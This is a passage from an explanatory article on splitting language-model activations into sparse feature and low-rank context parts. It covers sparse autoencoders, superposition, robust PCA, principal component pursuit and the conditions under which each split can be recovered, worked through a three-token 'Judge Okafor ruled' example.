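# Separating sparse features from low-rank context in neural network activations

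## What does it mean to split a network's activations into additive parts?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers those layers compute along the way are its activations. Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, needs a description of these numbers that people can understand. Additive decomposition is one family of such descriptions, in which the activations are a sum of parts, each with its own simple structure. For example, one part might represent brief events, such as the appearance of a name, while another represents what stays the same from word to word, such as the topic of a document.

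The idea came to language models from other fields, and it is easiest to see in video. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) turned each of 200 frames of airport footage into a column of 25,344 pixel values, then split the resulting matrix into a sum of two matrices. One had few independent columns and contained the still background, while the other had mostly zero entries and contained the people walking through. A person who never moved during the footage ended up in the background, because the method sorts pixels by how they vary over time, not by what they depict.

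### The activation tensor

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, which gives the update rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

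h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step works on each token alone.

Each entry of the stream is called a channel. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 channels. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) both use it as their test model. Running 1,000 documents of 512 tokens each through it and keeping the stream after every layer produces the activation tensor, an array of about 31 billion numbers with four axes: document, token position, layer and channel.

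Most methods take one layer at a time, which leaves three axes: document, position and channel. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) uses this form for its data. Laying all the documents end to end merges document and position into a single token axis. The result is a matrix X with one row per channel and one column per token, in this case 2,304 by 512,000. This is convenient, but many methods that work on X give the same answer if its columns are shuffled, so they don't use information about which tokens are neighbours in a sentence and which come from different documents.

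### Features, superposition and the dictionary

The residual stream is already a sum of terms from different layers, but splitting it by layer reveals little about what the activations mean. Single channels do not help much either. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no special reason for any single channel to represent anything. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of channels. A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that the network represents by one direction in activation space, and the length of the activation along that direction gives the feature's strength. The classic evidence for such directions is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

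If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, Gemma-2-2B could hold only 2,304 of them in its residual stream. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because they are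 seldom active together. The team warned that it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. They also had trouble defining a feature, and settled loosely on a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

A dictionary is the matrix D whose columns are the feature directions. A token's sparse code is the list of its feature strengths, most of which are zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show why the zeros matter. Red, green and blue are arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each colour is the sum of these arrows scaled by its amounts of red, green and blue. Dark red, with one third of red and nothing else, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red, two thirds of green and two thirds of blue lands on the same point, because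 equal amounts of all three colours cancel. The two colours therefore can't be distinguished from the point alone. Limiting each colour to at most two arrows removes the ambiguity, but leaves salmon and white without a code.

How crowded a dictionary is can be put as a number. Its coherence is the largest overlap, in absolute value, between any two of its columns once all have length one. For n directions in d dimensions the coherence is at least

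√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

which is 1/2 for the three colours. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions it is only about 0.02. Any single pair in a large dictionary can thus be very nearly at right angles, although the small overlaps add up when many features are active at once.

Nobody hands the researcher the dictionary of a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a dictionary and the codes together from recorded activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes a strength for each latent i (a latent is one entry of the SAE's code, together with its direction d_i):

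f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and w_i and c_i are learned. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + … + f_n(x) d_n

and training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises every active latent. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could shrink the second penalty to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. TopK SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

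### Rank, in an example with three tokens

SAEs belong to what *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) calls the case of many features. An older set of tools assumes there are fewer features than dimensions. These tools are based on rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix's columns span. In a rank-one matrix, every column is a multiple of a single vector.

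The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece consists of one direction over the channels, one pattern of strengths over the tokens, and a size, called the singular value. The sum of the k largest pieces is the closest rank-k matrix to the original. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean activation first, then applies the SVD.

Suppose a legal text contains the words "Judge Okafor ruled", one token each, and the network has three channels. The legal topic adds (1, 0, 0) to every token's activations, and the name adds (0, 1, 1) to the activations of "Okafor".

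| Token | Activation | Topic | Name | Leading SVD piece | Remaining SVD piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| Okafor | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (4/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| ruled | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, −1/3, −1/3) |

The topic part has rank one and the full activations have rank two, with singular values 2 and 1. The SVD's leading piece accounts for four fifths of the total squared size, so it summarizes the activations well, but it describes the text badly. It points along (2, 1, 1), a blend of topic and name, and puts a little of the name on every word. This happens because the SVD requires its pieces to be orthogonal as patterns over tokens too, while the topic is present on all three words and so overlaps with the name on one of them.

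### The general model

Putting the few-features and many-features pictures together gives

X = L + DS + E

X is the matrix of activations, channels by tokens. L is a part that is low-rank or changes slowly along the text. D is the dictionary, S holds one sparse code per token, and E is the error left over from the other terms. In the example, L is the topic column, D contains the direction (0, 1, 1), S is zero except for a 1 at "Okafor", and E is zero.

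Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, studied a sum of this form with a known D to find traffic anomalies in backbone networks. The airport video is the special case in which D is the identity matrix, so each event changes only one pixel. In a language model, D is unknown and has more columns than rows, and a single feature can change every channel at once. DS then has few zero entries even when almost all entries of S are zero. An ordinary SAE also fits this form, with its bias b as L. The bias is the same for every token, so L has rank one, and everything else that persists through a text has to go into the sparse codes or the error.

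Each term rests on an assumption about language. For DS, the assumption is that each feature matters on only a few tokens, like a name that appears once. SAEs rest on a stronger assumption, because their loss is a sum over tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) showed in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to treating the codes of successive tokens as independent draws from one distribution. If they were, a legal topic at one word would give no reason to expect a legal topic at the next, and the tenth token of a document should need about as many active features as the thousandth. Lubana and colleagues propose separating slow-moving context from fast-moving new information instead.

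"Low-rank" and "slow" are different assumptions about L. Low rank means that L uses only a few directions, shared by all the tokens in the matrix, while slowness means that neighbouring tokens have similar values. Shuffling the tokens destroys slowness but doesn't change the rank. If each of 1,000 documents has its own topic direction, the topic part can be constant within each document and have rank one there, yet its rank over the whole collection may reach 1,000. The neutral term for what a method assigns to position, document or preceding text is the context component, whether or not it is low-rank.

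Whether a word counts as context or as an event also depends on how much text is considered, not on the word alone. The name of a novel's heroine is an event in one sentence but close to background over a chapter, much like the motionless person in the airport.

### Rebuilding, uniqueness and use

A decomposition can succeed in three quite different senses, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

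The least demanding requirement is to reconstruct the activations, which means keeping the error E small. This is trivial by itself, since setting L equal to X and S to zero leaves no error. A low error is informative only if the rank of L or the number of active features is also limited.

A harder goal is identifiability, which means that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one decomposition, up to harmless changes such as renumbering the features or rescaling a direction and its strengths. The three tokens show how this can fail. Suppose L has rank one and only one token carries an event. Then "Judge" and "ruled" fix the topic direction at (1, 0, 0), and the event must be on "Okafor". But the topic's strength on "Okafor" is not fixed, because a topic of strength t and an event of (1 − t, 1, 1) fit the data perfectly for every t. Fixing it requires a further assumption, either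 that the topic has the same strength on every token or that the dictionary contains (0, 1, 1) and none of the other possible event directions.

Some matrices are both sparse and low-rank. Candès and colleagues give the example of a matrix with a single nonzero entry, then prove that the split can be recovered for more favourable matrices. Something close to their example occurs in practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction accounts for about 97% of the variance of the activations in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Without the first token of each text, the leading direction accounts for about 4%.

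In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define SAEs as identifiable if two trained independently on unlimited data would learn nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. They prove that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can match the first in accuracy and still activate different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. They also distinguish this stability between runs from recovery of the "true" concepts, which nobody can check without already knowing them. An unstable method cannot reliably recover the true concepts, but a stable method may also fail to recover them. For example, the SVD of the three tokens is stable because it is unique up to sign, yet it still blends the topic with the name.

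Interpretability ultimately aims to split activations into parts that the network uses. The basic test is ablation, which means removing a component from the activations and measuring the change in the network's output. A component can account for much of the variance without affecting later layers, and a small one can determine the next word. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for more than accurate reconstruction. A feature's effect on later layers should match the meaning researchers assign to it, and the features together should explain a good part of what the layer does. SAE training does not use those later effects, so they can serve as a check. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. However, they preferred the SAE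 to more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because they were concerned that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

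## When can a sparse part and a low-rank part be told apart?

If D is the identity matrix and E is zero, the general model becomes X = L + S, where L has low rank and S has few nonzero entries. Robust PCA is the problem of finding L and S from X. A single badly wrong entry in X can make ordinary PCA's estimate of L arbitrarily inaccurate, so robust PCA puts such entries into S and requires only the remainder to have low rank. Mathematicians understand this case much better than the one with an unknown dictionary.

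A matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and low-rank, so it can be all L, all S or any mixture of the two. Adding a second nonzero entry in another row and column does not remove the ambiguity. Tanner, Thompson and Vary (2018), in *Matrix rigidity and the ill-posedness of Robust PCA and matrix completion*, note that either entry can then go to either part. The split is also ambiguous when S has low rank. Suppose S is zero except in its first column, where it cancels the first column of L. Then X is L with its first column set to zero, which is also a low-rank matrix, so we cannot tell from X that a column was erased.

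The activations of "Judge Okafor ruled" are less extreme, but they have a similar problem:

| Channel | Judge | Okafor | ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The intended split puts the top row, which represents the legal topic, into L and the two remaining 1s, which represent the name, into S. But L could instead be the whole "Okafor" column, leaving the 1s for "Judge" and "ruled" in channel 1 to S. In both splits, L has rank one and S has two nonzero entries, so we can't choose between them by comparing rank and sparsity.

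### Incoherence and random positions

Candès and colleagues rule out such cases with one condition on L and another on S. Let L have n₁ rows, n₂ columns and rank r, and write its SVD as L = UΣV*. The columns of U are directions over the channels, and the columns of V are patterns over the tokens. The squared length of row i of U measures how far L's directions line up with channel i alone, and over all the channels it averages r/n₁. The incoherence condition with parameter μ limits how uneven these lengths can be:

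‖row i of U‖² ≤ μr/n₁

‖row j of V‖² ≤ μr/n₂

|(UV*)ᵢⱼ| ≤ √(μr/(n₁n₂))

If L is spread perfectly evenly, μ is 1. For the legal topic, which occupies one channel out of three, μ is 3. Concentration on a few tokens also raises μ. A direction that appears with equal strength on the first token of every 512-token document, and nowhere else, has μ of at least 512. GPT-2's unusually large first-token direction is roughly like this.

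The condition on S is that its m nonzero positions are chosen uniformly at random. This makes them very unlikely to crowd into a few columns. The nonzero entries can have any size and sign.

To find the split, one would like to minimise the rank of L plus some multiple of the number of nonzero entries in S. That problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Principal component pursuit replaces both counts with convex stand-ins, which have no false local minima. It solves

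minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = X

where ‖L‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of L's singular values, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. For square n × n matrices, Candès and colleagues proved that λ = 1/√n recovers both parts exactly, with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰, provided that

rank(L) ≤ ρ_r n / (μ (log n)²) and m ≤ ρ_s n²

The constants c, ρ_r and ρ_s are positive, but the theorem does not give their values. The result holds even when S corrupts a fixed fraction of all entries by any amount and the rank grows almost in proportion to n. λ needs no tuning because it depends only on the size of the matrix.

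For rectangular matrices, the larger dimension replaces n in λ and in the logarithm, and the smaller one replaces the remaining n in the rank bound. A Gemma-2-2B activation matrix with 2,304 channels and 512,000 tokens would have λ ≈ 0.0014 and a rank limit of about 13ρ_r/μ. A few directions shared by the whole collection might fit under that limit, but a thousand topic directions, one per document, would not, even though μ on the token side can be as low as 1 in that case.

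### Why the tangent spaces must meet only at zero

Such conditions arise because adding a small matrix N to L and subtracting it from S leaves the sum X unchanged. The new pair is a valid alternative to the old one only if L + N still has rank r and S − N is zero wherever S is zero.

For small N, the changes that preserve the rank are, to first order, those in the tangent space

T = {UA* + BV*}

where A and B are any matrices of the right shape. The first term changes how strongly each token uses L's existing directions, and the second changes the directions while keeping the patterns over tokens. T has dimension r(n₁ + n₂ − r). The changes that preserve the zeros of S make up a second space, Ω, of dimension m. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, showed that for someone who already knew T and Ω, recovery would be unique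 exactly when the two spaces have only the zero matrix in common. If they share any other N, one can move it from one part to the other for free.

In the legal text, Ω contains the matrices that are zero except in channels 2 and 3 of "Okafor". In each of these channels, any matrix in T has the same value for all three tokens. A matrix in both spaces must therefore be zero, so the intended split passes the test. The split fails if the name may also change channel 1, because the matrix with a single 1 at channel 1 of "Okafor" then belongs to both spaces. Adding multiples of that matrix to L changes the topic's strength on "Okafor", so the three tokens alone cannot determine that strength.

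Both splits of the legal text pass the test, so passing it does not rule out the rival split, in which the "Okafor" column is L. *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010) states that if the tangent spaces meet only at zero, the true pair is unique within a neighbourhood. Each split is therefore the only one in its neighbourhood, and the other lies far outside it.

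Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found a way to check the condition without computing an intersection. Let ξ(L) be the largest entry, in absolute value, that a matrix in T can have if its largest singular value is at most 1. This is small when L is well spread out. Let η(S) be the largest singular value that a matrix in Ω can have if its entries are all at most 1 in absolute value. This is small when S has few nonzero entries in each row and column. Suppose a matrix N belongs to both spaces and is scaled so that its largest singular value is 1. Its entries are then at most ξ(L) in absolute value, so its largest singular value is at most ξ(L)η(S). This is impossible if the product is less than 1, so in that case the spaces share only the zero matrix. The same argument shows that ξ(M)η(M) ≥ 1 for every nonzero matrix M. This is an uncertainty principle, meaning that no matrix can be both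 spread out and sparse by these measures.

If the product is below 1/6, the convex programme recovers both parts exactly for a range of weights. This guarantee doesn't depend on randomness, but the condition is very restrictive. A simpler version multiplies the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column by an incoherence measure that is at least √(r/n), and requires the result to be less than 1/12. With n = 2,304 and a perfectly spread L of rank one, that allows at most three nonzero entries in each row and column. Candès and colleagues can allow nonzero entries in a constant fraction of the matrix only because they assume the positions are random.

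Their proof constructs a certificate, a matrix Q that shows that moving any nonzero matrix from one part to the other increases the objective. Q must equal λ times the sign of the entry wherever S is nonzero, and its other entries must be smaller than λ in absolute value. Its component in T must be UV*, and the largest singular value of the remainder must be below 1. These conditions don't depend on the singular values of L or the magnitudes of S's entries, so the corrupted entries can be arbitrarily large. The conditions also explain why λ is of order 1/√n. An n × n matrix with random signs in a fixed fraction of its entries and zeros elsewhere has a largest singular value of order √n, and multiplying the matrix by λ keeps that value bounded as n grows.

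### Principal component pursuit, step by step

General-purpose convex solvers struggle with matrices larger than about 100 × 100. Candès and colleagues instead used an augmented Lagrange multiplier method, which adds two terms to the cost:

‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ + ⟨Y, X − L − S⟩ + (β/2)‖X − L − S‖²

The angle brackets stand for the sum of products of matching entries. The last term penalises any mismatch between X and L + S, with a fixed weight β. Y is a matrix of multipliers, which is updated until the mismatch disappears.

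The method relies on soft-thresholding. To soft-threshold a number by τ is to move it towards zero by τ, and to replace it with zero if its absolute value is less than τ. Starting from S = Y = 0, the algorithm repeats three updates:

1. Compute the SVD of X − S + Y/β and soft-threshold the singular values by 1/β. The result is the new L.
2. Soft-threshold every entry of X − L + Y/β by λ/β. The result is the new S.
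3. Add β(X − L − S) to Y.

The paper's printed listing swaps the two thresholds and has a wrong sign in the first update. The forms above follow from its cost function. Thresholding the singular values lowers the rank by removing weak directions, and thresholding the entries makes S sparse by removing small ones. Both steps shrink the values that remain, and Y compensates by accumulating the part of X still missing from the sum of the two parts. The algorithm stops when the mismatch is below one ten-millionth of the size of X. Almost all the computing time goes into the SVD, which only has to find the singular values above the threshold.

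For the legal text, the recommended settings β = 9/20 and λ = 1/√3 give thresholds of about 2.22 for singular values and 1.28 for entries. X has singular values 2 and 1 and no entry above 1, so L and S both stay at zero in the first round, and Y becomes 0.45X. The second round therefore starts from 2X, with singular values 4 and 2. Thresholding reduces the 4 to 1.78 and the 2 to zero, so L becomes a scaled copy of the SVD's blend of topic and name. Four entries of S then become about 0.12: channel 1 of "Judge" and "ruled", and channels 2 and 3 of "Okafor".

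The algorithm never breaks this tie. Its updates treat rows and columns alike, and swapping rows with columns turns the intended split into its rival, so every later round also treats the two splits equally. The algorithm therefore cannot put the topic in L and the name in S. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires L to be incoherent, because a topic confined to one channel is as far from incoherent as possible.

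### Recovery experiments

Principal component pursuit works very well on matrices that meet the conditions. Candès and colleagues multiplied random Gaussian factors to produce n × n matrices L of rank 0.05n, with n from 500 to 3,000, and added ±1 at random to 5% or 10% of the entries. In every case the method found the correct rank and the correct number of nonzero entries, with a relative error in L of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. It needed 15 to 17 SVDs at every size and took about three seconds for the smallest matrices and three minutes for the largest.

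They then tested the limits of recovery by varying the rank of L and the density of S in 400 × 400 matrices, with ten trials for each combination. A trial counted as a success if the relative error in L was at most 0.001. Recovery was reliable over a large region, including cases where S was 20 times the size of L. This region did not shrink, and even seemed to widen, when S's entries had the same signs as L's, although matching signs might be expected to disguise them. When the algorithm was told which entries were corrupted and treated them as missing, nuclear norm minimisation recovered L over a far wider range of ranks and densities. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the corrupted entries.

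Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran a similar test on 25 × 25 matrices, also with ten trials per setting, and recovered both parts when the rank and the number of nonzero entries were low enough. The range of good weights in their theorem depends on ξ(L) and η(S), which nobody knows in advance, so they suggested solving the problem for many weights and looking for a range over which the answer stays the same. This check is also useful on real data, although a stable answer may be wrong.

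Real data fit the assumptions less well. The airport video needed 806 rounds, and 58 photographs of one face under different lighting needed 642. In the photographs, S picked up reflections in the eyes and shadows. Candès and colleagues acknowledged that people and shadows cover connected patches of an image, not random pixels, so their theorem does not guarantee these results. They thought such departures from the model might explain the far larger number of rounds. They also proposed, but did not test, applying the method to text. In a table of documents and word frequencies, L could capture the words common to all documents and S the few keywords that set each one apart.

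### Noise, and columns that are wrong throughout

Exact equality between X and L + S is unrealistic for measured data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, let every entry contain some additional error E, of total size at most δ. They minimise the same cost but require only that ‖X − L − S‖ ≤ δ. Under the conditions of the exact theorem, the estimates L̂ and Ŝ satisfy

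‖L̂ − L‖² + ‖Ŝ − S‖² ≤ C n² δ²

with high probability. Doubling the noise thus at most doubles the guaranteed error, but the constant is poor. For n = 200, the explicit bound in the paper allows the combined error to be about 3,600 times δ. Simulations at that size, with rank 10 and a fifth of the entries corrupted, had an error only about twice that of an oracle, a least-squares fit that knows T and Ω in advance. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their analysis probably loses a factor of n.

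Assuming that sparsity occurs entry by entry is a different kind of limitation. Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Subspace Learning*, explain it with a survey in which each column holds one respondent's answers. Typing mistakes corrupt sparse entries, but a respondent who lies throughout corrupts a whole column. Whole-column corruption looks closer to what happens in activations, where a single feature event can change every channel of a token.

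Outlier pursuit is the corresponding method. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, write X = L + C, where C is zero except in a fraction γ of its columns, and minimise ‖L‖_* plus λ times the sum of the lengths of C's columns. They need incoherence only for V, so L may line up with a single channel as long as no direction in it depends on just a few tokens. The corrupted columns must also lie outside the space spanned by L's columns. The method then recovers that space and identifies the outliers exactly if

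γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr)

If L has rank one and is perfectly spread, up to 6.9% of the columns can be outliers. A 15-token version of the legal text just meets this condition if "Okafor" is the only name and the topic is equally strong on all 14 other tokens, because one token in 15 is 6.7%. A three-token version does not meet it, because one token in three is 33%.

The fraction of outlier tokens that any method can handle shrinks as the rank r rises. Xu and colleagues observe that the problem has no unique answer once this fraction, γ, reaches 1/(r + 1). For example, if the tokens lie in equal groups on r + 1 linearly independent lines, any r of the lines span an r-dimensional space, so any one of the groups could be the outliers.

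Outlier pursuit works equally well when the same rotation is applied to every column. This is an important advantage for neural networks, because the channels of a residual stream have no special status. Principal component pursuit lacks this property, because rotating the channels can turn one nonzero entry into thousands. However, outlier pursuit does not recover L in the corrupted columns. It can find the topic direction and flag "Okafor", but it cannot determine how much of that token's activation is topic. It also needs most columns to be clean, and in a language model almost every token probably carries some feature event. Superposition, where events share an overcomplete dictionary, requires a model different from both.

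### When no best split exists

The decomposition problem can have no solution as well as too many. If L has rank at most r and S has at most s nonzero entries, there may be no sum L + S that is closest to the data. Tanner and colleagues proved that the set of such sums is not closed, so a sequence of matrices inside the set can approach a limit outside it.

The legal text is an example if the budget is one rank and one sparse entry. No such pair reproduces X exactly, since changing any single entry of X leaves a matrix of rank two or three. But for any small ε > 0, let L be the direction (1/ε, 1, 1) with strength 1 on "Okafor" and ε on the other two tokens, and let the only nonzero entry of S be 1 − 1/ε, in channel 1 of "Okafor". Their sum matches X except for four entries that are ε instead of 0, so the error is 2ε. At ε = 0.01 the error is 0.02, while L contains an entry of 100 and S an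 entry of −99. As ε shrinks, the fit always improves, but the large entries in L and S grow without limit and nearly cancel. Tanner and colleagues use the same pattern with a 0 where the row and column cross.

This also happens with larger matrices. They proved that the set of n × n sums is not closed whenever (r + 1)(s + 2) ≤ n, and also when (r + 2)^(3/2) √s ≤ n if s is r times a square number. For n = 2,304 and rank 10, the second condition holds when the sparse part can have up to 2,890 nonzero entries, or about 0.05% of the matrix. A similar failure affects arrays with three axes.

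In tests on two 3 × 3 matrices of this pattern, four popular algorithms that fix r and s in advance drove the error towards zero while L and S diverged. Tanner and colleagues chose the matrices so that the algorithms' default starting points would trigger this divergence. On random matrices of the same family, they did not usually see it unless they started the algorithms near a diverging sequence. Principal component pursuit cannot diverge, because the objective it minimizes includes the size of both parts. But on the one matrix where they tried it, no value of λ gave a rank-one part and a single sparse entry. As λ increased, the solution went from rank zero with five sparse entries to rank two with five, and then to rank two with none.

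Incoherence removes this problem as well. Tanner and Vary (2020), in *Compressed sensing of low-rank plus sparse matrices*, showed that the set is closed if L must satisfy the bounds on the rows of U and V with

μ < √(n₁n₂)/(r√s)

Squaring this condition shows that the sparse entries must make up less than 1/(μr)² of the matrix, which is 1% for a perfectly spread L of rank 10. Below this limit, an incoherent L and a sparse S cannot point in nearly opposite directions, so they cannot cancel. With q = μr√s/√(n₁n₂), neither part can be larger than 1/√(1 − q²) times X. At q = 1/2, each part is at most about 15% larger than X. Because the parts are bounded, a best split within the budget exists, but it may not be unique. For a rank-1 L and one sparse entry in a 3 × 3 matrix, the condition is μ < 3. In the diverging splits of the legal text, μ approaches 3 as ε goes to zero.

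## Which of these conditions does superposition break?

Robust PCA assumes that an event changes only a few entries of the activation matrix, but under superposition a single feature usually changes every channel. Suppose a dictionary D for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 directions, and 50 features are active on each token. Each column of the sparse code S then has 50 nonzero entries out of 16,384, or 0.3%, while all 2,304 entries in the same column of DS are nonzero. Principal component pursuit can handle errors in a fixed fraction of the entries, but not in all of them.

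A change of coordinates might help when there are fewer features than channels. If the directions are linearly independent, multiplying X by the pseudo-inverse of D gives each feature its own channel and leaves a new background matrix plus S. A wide dictionary has no such inverse, because many different codes produce the same activations. Mardani and Mateos tried this approach on a matrix with twice as many columns as rows and then applied principal component pursuit, which performed very poorly.

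### Sparse codes behind dense activations

The alternative is to leave the activations as they are and require only the code to be sparse. Mardani and Mateos write this model as Y = X₀ + RA₀, which is the general model X = L + DS with a known, wide D and no error term. Their convex program is

minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + DS = X

Their application has the same geometry as superposition. Internet2, a US backbone network, had 41 links carrying 121 traffic flows between 11 nodes. Engineers can easily measure the load on each link, but an abnormal surge in one flow raises the load on every link along its route. D is the routing matrix, with one row per link and one column per flow. Normal traffic has low rank because it follows common daily patterns. On three weeks of data from 2008, the program detected 93% of the anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 4%. The reference anomalies were themselves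 estimates, obtained by running principal component pursuit on the individual flows.

Tanner and Vary studied a similar-looking compressed problem, where a single linear map acts on all of L + S. They proved that the number of measurements needed is roughly the number of free parameters, r(n₁ + n₂ − r) + s, times a logarithmic factor, where s is the number of nonzero entries in S. Their result does not carry over to superposition, because there the dictionary acts only on S, and L reaches the activations unchanged.

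### When the split is unique

As before, let T be the space of changes that preserve L's rank to first order, and let Ω contain the matrices that are zero wherever S is zero. Ω now consists of codes, with one row per feature, so its members must pass through D before one can compare them with activations. Let Ω_D be the space of all products DH with H in Ω. Lemma 1 of Mardani and Mateos states that, for someone who knows T and Ω, the split is unique if and only if

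- DH is nonzero for every nonzero H in Ω, and
- T and Ω_D have only the zero matrix in common.

Robust PCA does not need the requirement that DH be nonzero, because its dictionary is the identity matrix, which never maps a nonzero code to zero. A wide dictionary can map a nonzero code to zero. For example, if all three colour arrows are active on a token, adding the same amount to each leaves the activation unchanged.

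Nobody knows in advance which features are active. Two codes with k active features each can differ in 2k places, so guaranteeing a unique code requires every set of 2k columns of D to be linearly independent. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs a decoder with this property and proves that every code with k active features is then the unique sparsest explanation of a noise-free activation. Exact dependence is rare in high dimensions. Any 2,304 directions chosen at random in 2,304 dimensions are almost surely independent, which would make codes with up to 1,152 active features unique. Near-dependence is a bigger problem in practice, because it turns small errors in the activations into large errors in the code.

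The condition on T and Ω_D fails when a feature's direction lies among the directions of L. For example, suppose the dictionary contains a feature for court vocabulary with the same direction as the topic, (1, 0, 0). If that feature is active on "Okafor", the topic's strength on that token is again undetermined.

### What the recovery theorem requires

Four numbers measure how close a problem is to failing. P_T is the orthogonal projection onto T, P_U is the orthogonal projection onto the directions of L, d_i is a column of D, and UV* comes from the SVD of L.

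| Quantity | Definition | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| μ(T, Ω_D) | largest ‖P_T(Z)‖/‖Z‖ for nonzero Z in Ω_D | some combination of active features resembles a change in L |
| δ_k | smallest δ with (1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Du‖²/c ≤ (1 + δ)‖u‖² for every u with at most k nonzero entries | k features can nearly cancel or strongly reinforce each other |
| γ_R(U) | largest ‖P_U d_i‖/‖d_i‖ over all features | a feature lies almost inside the background directions |
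| ξ_R(U, V) | largest absolute entry of D*UV* | a few features may suffice to build the background on some token |

The overlap μ(T, Ω_D) is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two spaces, and is unrelated to the incoherence parameter μ of robust PCA. δ_k is the restricted isometry constant, and c is a scaling factor that equals 1 for directions of length one. For the three colours, δ₂ is 1/2, and δ₃ is 1 because the three arrows can cancel completely. If no token has more than k active features, then μ(T, Ω_D) < 1 and δ_k < 1 are enough to satisfy Lemma 1.

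The convex program's problem is harder because it must also find T and Ω. For example, adding one code entry on one more token might lower the rank of L by one. The new split would then be as simple as the old one if we only count rank and nonzero code entries. Small values of γ_R and ξ_R protect against such exchanges.

Theorem 1 of Mardani and Mateos assumes that D has orthonormal rows and that no row or column of S has more than k nonzero entries. It guarantees a λ for which the program recovers both parts exactly if all four quantities are small enough, different features overlap little, and L does not depend on just a few tokens. The limits tighten as the rank r, the cap k and the total number s of nonzero entries grow. The strengths can have any size. A linear change of channels can make the rows of any dictionary orthonormal if they are independent, but nobody can check the other conditions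 in general because computing δ_k is NP-hard.

The cap k is the most obvious problem for language. One of the theorem's inequalities implies √2 kθ < 1, where θ is the largest overlap between two feature directions. For 16,384 equally long directions in 2,304 dimensions, θ is at least 0.019, so k can be at most 36 even with the best possible dictionary. This cap applies both to the number of features active on a token and to the number of tokens on which a feature is active. A feature active on 10% of 1,000 tokens has 100 nonzero entries in its row, and one active on 0.1% of 512,000 tokens has 512. Collecting more text makes this worse because it adds nonzero entries to the rows without raising the cap.

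Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA*, removed both the cap on rows and the orthonormality assumption. They still limit the number of active features per token, and they add a limit on the total:

s ≤ (1 − μ)² N / (2r)

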